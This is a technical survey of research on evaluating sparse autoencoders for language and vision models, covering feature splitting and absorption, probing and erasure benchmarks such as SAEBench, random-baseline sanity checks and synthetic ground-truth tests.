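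Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people, because the models' clusters scored better on a measure that penalises both the detail of a grouping and the spread within its groups. This comparison favours the models because their clusters were made with k-means, which minimises that spread, whereas the human categories were never fitted to the models' vectors. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of human categories when they measured agreement, so that test could not show whether a model would divide the items more finely.

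For parts of speech, the LLaMA-3-8B experiment by Bondielli and colleagues shows both splitting and overlap. The groups of latents for the 17 tags contained 498 latents in total, and 12% of these belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these latents did about as well as one that used all the latents. On new text, a word nearly always activated the group for its own tag, but on average it also activated two or three other groups.

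The categories overlapped in recognisable ways. The groups for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions overlapped, and English uses words such as "after" and "since" as both. The same latents would match the Penn Treebank's categories more cleanly, because it gives the two classes a single tag. Function-word categories needed few latents, but Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may be because those categories contain few words. A handful of latents for particular words, such as "the", could cover most determiners even if the model had no general category for them.

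Two models trained on the same labels can also form different categories, even when both give the correct answer. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) extended the clustering method to RoBERTa, its multilingual relative XLM-R, and Llama-2-7B. In one example, RoBERTa and XLM-R had been fine-tuned on identical data and gave the same correct answer for a word. RoBERTa's cluster for the word consisted mostly of units of measurement, while XLM-R's was a large mixed group with many finance words. A single example can't show how common such differences are. Manipulating the cluster most relevant to a prediction changed the prediction up to 46% of the time, so at least some of the clusters affect what the models do.

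### Discovery methods impose categories too

Researchers who let categories emerge don't need human-defined ones for the search, but their own choices still affect the results. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters to avoid very large and very small ones, and a different number would have produced different splits. They also limited the data because their algorithm's memory use grows with the square of the number of words, reaching about 400 GB for 200,000 words. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) note that K-means handles far more data but may form less coherent groups, so they propose learning a fixed list of reference vectors instead.

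The assumptions of sparse autoencoders are less visible. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that the rule for deciding which latents fire limits which concepts a latent can capture. In a standard (ReLU) autoencoder, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold. It therefore fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant with adjustable thresholds. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the *k* strongest latents for each input, which allows more flexible boundaries but uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated concepts.

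The researchers tested this on artificial data that they had built from known concepts. When a flat boundary could isolate a cluster of points, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched the cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1. When no flat boundary could, their F1 never exceeded 0.5. In another test, the concepts varied along 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK reconstructed each concept well only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

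The problem also appeared with parts of speech. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar, and the parts of speech took up different numbers of dimensions in its activations. Their own autoencoder, SpaDE, activates latents according to distance from learned reference points. It had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders matched them less well. An evaluator with only a ReLU autoencoder might have attributed the mismatch to the network. SpaDE also relies on assumptions. It works best when distance separates the concepts, and it can divide them too finely.

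Some concepts may not suit a list of separate units. Earlier researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways of capturing such a shape. Methods that treat concepts as directions need a group of latents that together span the plane of the circle, while methods that treat concepts as points place landmarks along the circle. The two approaches would produce different lists of categories from the same circle, and neither list would show that the model had split "day of the week" into parts.

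Even with the method fixed, the categories can depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once using the weights that detect each latent and once using the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For smaller autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even when nine were compared, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

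Many of the latents without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. So a latent with a clear meaning may not appear in another run. Agreement between runs was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones and rose with longer training, but it fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found no sign that feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one, was the main cause of the disagreement. They recommend treating the latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the full list of features the model uses.

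Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate of recurrence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none.

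Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that made up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable latents. They were not simply noise, because as a group they occupied nearly the same region of the activations in every run, though each autoencoder divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an autoencoder can recover such a region correctly without recovering the individual features in it.

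A split or an odd grouping found in a single run may therefore be a product of that run rather than a feature of the network. Repeating the search helps check this. Michael and colleagues trained their probe five times for each task, and the main patterns, including the grouping of small numbers with ordinals, held across the runs.

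## How are sparse autoencoders scored against labelled concepts?

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed latents, so an evaluator with a list of labelled concepts has to decide which latents to compare with each concept. Scoring methods differ in how they match latents to concepts and how they use the matched latents.

### Predicting a label from a few latents

K-sparse probing tests whether a handful of units is enough to predict a labelled concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, developed it for neurons, the network's own units, and tested more than 100 concepts on seven language models. Applied to an autoencoder, it usually works like this:

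1. Collect texts with and without the concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and run them through the model and the autoencoder.
2. Average each latent's strength over each text.
3. Keep the *k* latents whose averages differ most between the two groups.
4. Train a linear classifier on those *k* latents and test it on new texts.

With *k* = 1, the score measures how well the best single latent matches the label. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this version with 61 labelled datasets in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a separate small probe to each latent and recorded the lowest loss for each dataset. When they trained autoencoders on GPT-4, the score improved during training, even though training didn't use the labels.

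The evaluator chooses the labels, and Gao and colleagues warn that the measure "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". One of the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues collected labels headlines by whether they ran on a newspaper's front page. Editors make that distinction, but a language model may have little use for a latent that tracks it.

The evaluator also chooses the negative examples. If the evaluator looks for a "politician" unit by contrasting politicians' names with random words, a unit for people in general would score just as well. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95. In a raw count, titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among non-titles that they had barely affected the score.

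Precision and recall are more informative than F1 alone because they help show whether a unit is narrower or broader than the label. One neuron fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, and another fired on passive verbs and neighbouring prepositions. Neither matches a textbook category, and Gurnee and colleagues caution against assuming that a model's categories will be familiar to people.

### Deleting the matched latents

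Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, go a step further and delete the matched latents. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then look for the latents that carry gender, using a separate gender probe with weights **p**. For a latent with direction **d**,

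effect = (**d** · **p**) × (mean strength on one gender − mean strength on the other)

They set the latents with the largest effects to zero and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is that of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If accuracy is 60% before deletion and 81% after, and the best possible is 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.6.

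Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets with several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The researchers train one probe per class, delete the latents matched to one class, and compare the damage:

TPP = mean drop in accuracy for the targeted class − mean drop for the other classes

Both measures are fast because the probes are applied directly to the autoencoder's output. For the same reason, the measures test whether information about the concept has been removed from the reconstruction, not whether the network uses that information.

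In one version of SCR, a language model reads passages on which each latent fires and decides whether the latent concerns gender or profession. After the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with their own labels on 60 examples was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. SCR scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, which suggests the judge can be left out.

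SCR still assumes that gender and profession are separate concepts. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT grouped "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny". A latent that captured this cluster accurately would score badly on SCR, because deleting it would remove information about both gender and profession. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures rest on "subjective hypotheses" about what an autoencoder should learn.

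### Labels from the rules of a game

Board games avoid the problem of careless annotators, because a program can work out the exact position from the list of moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks, the Othello network described earlier and a similar one for chess. Each label records whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square, which gives 768 labels for chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello.

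Each autoencoder received two scores. *Coverage* is the F1 of the best single latent for each label, averaged over the labels. *Board reconstruction* uses all latents that are at least 95% precise for a label and predicts that label whenever any of them fires. The score is the average F1 of the predicted boards. The table gives the best results.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
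|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders captured about half of the labelled concepts when scored by coverage, but most of them when scored by reconstruction. A latent that fires on a common arrangement of several pieces is precise for each of those pieces but misses most boards on which any one of them appears. Such latents lower the coverage score and raise the reconstruction score. Coverage also averages over labels, while reconstruction averages over boards, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to how each measure matches latents to labels.

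Even with exact labels, someone must still choose which facts to label. For chess, the researchers used their knowledge of the game to add strategic concepts, such as a pinned piece. They also noticed that latents tracked "my king" more than "the white king", consistent with what Nanda and colleagues had found for Othello. They therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing. If they had used every move, labelling pieces by colour would have lowered the scores of latents that correctly tracked whether a piece was "mine".

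### Comparing with a dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, start from a task that earlier researchers had already traced through GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the network should continue with "Mary". It does this by detecting the repeated name and its position, ruling that name out and copying the other one. Makelov and colleagues therefore label each prompt with three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. They use the labels to build a supervised dictionary, whose features stand for values of these attributes by design, and compare autoencoders with it in three tests:

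- **Reconstruction.** They replace the network's activations with the dictionary's version and measure how well the network still does the task.
- **Control.** They try to change an attribute, such as the name the network should produce, by swapping as few features as possible. A search chooses the features afresh for each prompt, so they don't need names or a fixed match to an attribute.
- **Interpretation.** They look for the attribute values that best predict when each feature fires, using F1.

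The control test depends least on human categories, because a dictionary of unnameable features could get full marks if it allowed precise edits. People still choose which attributes to edit, but the evidence for their choice is unusually good here because the attributes come from a study of the network's computation. Few tasks have been studied so closely, though, and Makelov and colleagues accept that they may overlook useful dictionaries that don't fit "this human-chosen ontology".

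The autoencoders had interpretable features for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. When two attributes had slightly different magnitudes in the activations, the autoencoders tended to learn only the larger one, even if the smaller one affected the answer. They also tended to split a two-valued attribute into many features with no clear meaning. Both faults reappeared in small artificial examples.

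### Scoring a written description

Description scoring, which tests how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity, needs no labelled dataset. Bills and others at OpenAI introduced a version in 2023 that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Gao and colleagues object that this version depends too heavily on recall. They cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" gets a high score, although it wrongly predicts activity on every other "stop". The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. Measuring precision properly would mean running an expensive model over a lot of text in which the latent is inactive.

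*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, uses a simpler version. A language model acting as judge is given a description of the latent and 14 passages, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly. If the latent does not fire on any of the random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71%, so a score of 80% is only nine points better than that.

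People don't choose the concepts in advance here, but a latent scores well only if ordinary language can describe it briefly.

### How SAEBench combines the tests

SAEBench has eight measures, and only reconstruction does without human categories.

| Measure | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a given sparsity | Nothing |
| Description score | Ordinary language, applied by a language model |
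| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks on topics, products, sentiment, professions and languages |
| Feature absorption | The first letter of each word |
| SCR | Pairs of attributes treated as separate, such as gender and profession |
| TPP | Groups of similar classes, such as five professions |
| RAVEL | Attributes of cities and Nobel Prize winners |
| Unlearning | A line between dangerous biology and other knowledge |

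To test unlearning, the researchers find latents that fire on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how many questions about dangerous biology the model then gets wrong, provided it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the tests to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that it learns general and specific latents together, did best on five of the eight measures, although its reconstruction was slightly worse than the other designs'. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and description scores rose, while SCR and absorption got worse for most designs. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. The researchers suspect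 that such a small model represents professions and spelling too weakly for the labels to be a fair test.

They advise against combining the measures into a single number and note that the labelled concepts involve only a fraction of each autoencoder's latents. The approach is still in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports description scores, TPP and one-latent probing.

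### Feature absorption

A word's first letter is an unusually clear label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used it to study Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that can reliably name first letters. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and found the autoencoder latent most similar to it. No autoencoder's latents matched the probes' performance. The letter latents were precise but missed many words when the autoencoder allowed few active latents per word. Allowing more helped them catch more words, but they also fired on wrong ones.

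One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the S probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the S direction. Deleting it damaged the model's answer far more than deleting any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from it, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

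This is feature absorption, and Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let **f**₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and **f**₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The word "short" always has both, so its activation is **f**₁ + **f**₂. An autoencoder can reconstruct it in two ways:

- Without absorption, one latent adds **f**₁ and another adds **f**₂. Each has strength 1, for a total of 2.
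- With full absorption, the "short" latent adds **f**₁ + **f**₂ by itself at strength 1, and the S latent is silent. The total is 1.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1, which raises the second penalty to about 1.41, still less than 2. There are also intermediate solutions in which the general latent fires weakly. The penalty can be reduced in this way whenever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

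To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues look for words on which all of a letter's main latents are silent, although the probe gets the letter right. They count a case as absorption if one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. Then

absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases the probe classifies correctly

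"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and others trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders, differed greatly between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't be measured after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to another position in the text. SAEBench uses a revised score that includes these partial and shared cases and doesn't require the latent to affect the model's answer.

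### A faulty autoencoder or the wrong label?

In absorption, a latent that seems to represent "starts with S" fails to fire on some words that start with S. This may be a defect of the autoencoder, which hides a general feature that the network has. Or the network may have no single unit for "starts with S", in which case the failures show that the label was wrong.

An experiment on artificial data supports the first explanation. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature failed to fire on some inputs that contained it. Absorption can therefore occur even when the label is exactly right.

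The case of "short" also looks like a defect in the autoencoder. The probe's direction worked on words it had not been trained on, so the words share something, and the model's answer for "short" depended on that direction. Matryoshka autoencoders show much less absorption on the same network, which also suggests that the autoencoder is at fault. However, a design that encourages general latents might find some that the network doesn't use.

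This evidence doesn't apply to every low score, because the test assumes that the human label is the correct unit. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from harmless splitting, as when an autoencoder has one latent for capital L and another for small l. They count an extra latent as part of a split if adding it to the classifier raises F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose a network really has two categories of S words, one with 95% of them and one with 5%, and an autoencoder finds both. Adding the latent for the smaller category raises F1 from 0.974 to 1. This gain is below the threshold, so that latent would not count as part of a split, and the words it covers could count as absorbed. For a label less clear-cut than a first letter, calling the gap a defect would require separate evidence that the network uses the general category.

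### Matching one latent or several

Splitting affects any score based on the best single latent. Suppose a model holds "capital L" and "small l" as separate features, 60% of the words with L have the capital, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each feature. An evaluator grades it against the label "letter L":

| Latents matched to "letter L" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital L" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
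| "Small l" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One-to-one matching gives a score of 0.75 to a faultless dictionary that has a separate latent for each of the two kinds of L. A worse dictionary, with a single latent that fires on both kinds, would score 1. Scoring the two latents together removes the penalty.

But group scoring can be too generous. If the model had a single feature for L and the autoencoder split it in two, the pair would also score 1. Without a limit on group size, a dictionary with a separate latent for every word that begins with L would score 1 too. The evaluator therefore has to choose a limit. SAEBench reports probing with one, two and five latents but concentrates on one, because a single latent is easiest for people to interpret. The autoencoders' lead over principal component analysis, a simpler method, grew as the number rose from one to five.

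Latents can also combine as a union or an intersection. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "athlete" might be a union of units for different sports, only one of which fires for each person. "Living female soccer player" is more likely to be an intersection of three units that all fire together. In both cases a probe does badly with one unit and well with several, so we can't tell from the score alone which combination the model uses.

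### Changing one attribute of an image

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, published in June, propose a many-to-one method for vision models. They reduce each latent to whether it fires on an image, then build a group for each labelled attribute:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute, with more weight on precision than on recall.
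2. Set aside the images that this latent covers, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Treat the group as active if any of its latents fires.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves F1, or when the group has three.

For "letter L", this procedure would find the latents for the capital and small letter one after the other. It works for concepts that are unions of latents but not for intersections. The paper gives the example of a "striped belly", which an autoencoder splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. A group that is active when either latent fires would also be active for every striped wing and every plain belly.

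Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They tested four autoencoder designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on two vision models. Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did, but scored well below linear probes.

A matched latent may still be responding to something that merely accompanies the attribute. To check, the researchers had an image-editing model make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pictures, based on the CUB dataset, a plain breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In everyday scenes from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, one kind of object disappears. An automatic classifier and then people checked the edits. For each pair, the latents matched to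 "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

score = average change in the added attribute's group − average change in the removed attribute's group

A group's change is +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. For scenes, where objects are only removed, the first term is zero.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less selectively to the edits. On the birds, TopK autoencoders matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four designs. Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall. Across all the autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on the birds. On the scenes, the correlation was close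 to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend using dictionaries of moderate size and both scores.

Large dictionaries may represent the images just as well despite the decline. If a large dictionary divides "spotted breast" among ten latents for different kinds of bird, a group of three will miss many of the edits, even if the other seven respond correctly. The groups also depend on the original labels, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, and in CUB a single worker labelled each photograph. A latent matched to a wrong label can fail the editing test even if it responds reliably to what the picture shows.

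## Do these scores tell good autoencoders from bad ones?

A score can help researchers choose between autoencoders only if poor ones get low scores. Researchers can check this by scoring an autoencoder that is bound to be poor because part of it is random.

### Autoencoders with random parts

An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the directions that latents add to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while restricting one of the two parts:

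- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs excite a latent stay random. The firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for a design called BatchTopK with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

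| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on each measure, and also on description scores, where it got 0.87 against the autoencoder's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a labelled concept by chance.

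These baselines are only partly random, however, because training still shapes the other half of the autoencoder. Even a nearly frozen direction can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a given random direction, so training can give a latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature helps most. This doesn't explain the whole result, because with a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, causal editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

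The trained autoencoders' lead was also more consistent than it appears from the summary figures. Across three layers of two models, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. On two of the three layers, the editing test could hardly have shown a difference, because even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and an edit that changes nothing can score 0.5.

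*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit of SAEBench, tested a fully random autoencoder and one with a trained encoder but a shuffled decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction.

| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Description score | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
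| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random autoencoder scored lower on every measure, so the tests can detect a complete failure to learn. But it still scored 0.74 on probing, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a reader who didn't know it was random might take it for a weak but meaningful autoencoder.

Shuffling the decoder did not change probing or description scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. This helps explain why an autoencoder with a frozen decoder did so well at probing in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. Probing used only the encoder, which had been trained.

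### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and computed description scores for a sample of latents.

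In the larger models, latents from random networks got description scores similar to those from trained networks, but in the smallest models they scored lower. In a control, a trained network received a new random vector for every token instead of the token's usual one, and its description scores were near chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find easily described latents for single words. In the control, the input vector no longer identifies the word, and the scores fall sharply. Consistent with this explanation, latents from random networks fired mostly on one or a few distinct tokens in every layer, while those from the trained network became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

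A high description score therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but it doesn't show that the network learned the category. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

The same kind of check gave a very different result for the board-game networks, where latents from a random network could hardly reconstruct the board. The difference probably comes from the labels. The state of a square depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent for a single move can't determine it, whereas a latent for a single word can often reveal the topic or language of a text.

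### How many true features does an autoencoder recover?

Random baselines can show that a score is too easy to obtain, but they can't show whether it ranks trained autoencoders correctly. Checking the ranking requires knowing the true features, which is possible only with artificial data.

In a simple version, Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, which served as the features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

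They then made some features far more common than others, as in real networks. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK's success may depend on the data being simple, since on Gemma its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions came to theirs.

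Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

**a** = Σ *c*ᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**

where **d**ᵢ is the fixed direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ is its strength (zero unless the feature fires) and **b** is a constant. About 34 features fire at a time. Most features belong to family trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings never fire together. Autoencoders get only 4,096 latents, because real models probably also have more features than an autoencoder has latents.

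A score called GT-MCC measures how well an autoencoder recovers the known directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

GT-MCC = (1/*m*) Σ |**w**ⱼ · **d**ᵢ|

Here **w**ⱼ is the direction of latent *j*, all directions have length 1, the sum runs over the chosen pairs, and *m* is the number of pairs. Suppose there are two features and two latents. The first latent has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the two features, and the second has 0.8 and 0.3. Both latents resemble the first feature, but only one can be paired with it, so the autoencoder gets no extra credit for finding the same feature twice. The best pairing gives a GT-MCC of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

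Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that features are directions. That assumption is true by design in this test, but none of the five types of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each latent to detect its closest feature, the best autoencoders had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, reached 0.974 when trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features.

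Reconstruction was also a poor guide to the quality of the latents. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly, while Matryoshka autoencoders did the reverse. Reconstruction is the only SAEBench measure that doesn't need human categories, so this result rules out the most obvious way to avoid them.

Even when the true features are known, studies can rank the designs differently. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four designs on the same artificial data, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. They used their own training settings and a different measure, which averages each feature's similarity to its closest latent without requiring one-to-one pairing. The ranking may depend on either the settings or the measure.

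### Which scores track true quality?

Chanin used this artificial data to test whether three of SAEBench's measures give higher scores to autoencoders with a higher GT-MCC. The test covered 35 autoencoders from five designs at seven levels of sparsity.

The tests needed artificial concepts to replace the human ones. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, rather than whether a text is in French. Other tasks combine two or three features with "and" or "or", just as "letter L" means capital L or small L. The table gives rank correlations with GT-MCC, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

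| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. Its scores correlated with GT-MCC at every setting, and the correlation was low or negative on a control that used features too rare for these autoencoders to cover. But with 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen latents together can detect a feature even if none of them matches it well, so a high score at this setting does little to distinguish a good autoencoder from a mediocre one.

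At its standard setting of ten deletions, TPP had essentially no correlation with GT-MCC. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, on the control features, where a sound measure should show none.

SCR's correlation was 0.65 at the standard setting. Chanin also used SCR to score a perfect dictionary, whose latents had exactly the directions and firing patterns of the 4,096 most common features, but it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The fixed number of deletions may be part of the reason. Removing one feature from a perfect dictionary requires deleting only one latent, so deleting ten also removes nine that stand for something else. With 500 deletions, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

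SCR's correlation also depended on how the artificial data was set up. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions, in which features fired more often, less often or at more varied strengths. Each version had only five trained autoencoders, so the individual figures are rough. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

### Small differences

Most research on autoencoders compares similar designs, so a score also has to be precise. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to estimate how much two autoencoders' scores must differ for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. That gap is 0.035 for SAEBench's own one-latent probing test and 0.004 for a version with 113 datasets instead of five. TPP at ten deletions averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so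 a single run gives little information.

Scores should also rise as an autoencoder trains. Chanin tracked four autoencoders over 1.5 billion tokens of text. With 50 or more deletions, TPP fell during training for all four. This undermines the results on artificial data, where TPP's correlations were better at those settings. SCR fell for two of the four even at ten deletions.

The audit then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. On several measures, including SAEBench's own version of one-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each start. The best variant also depended on the measure. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different autoencoders.

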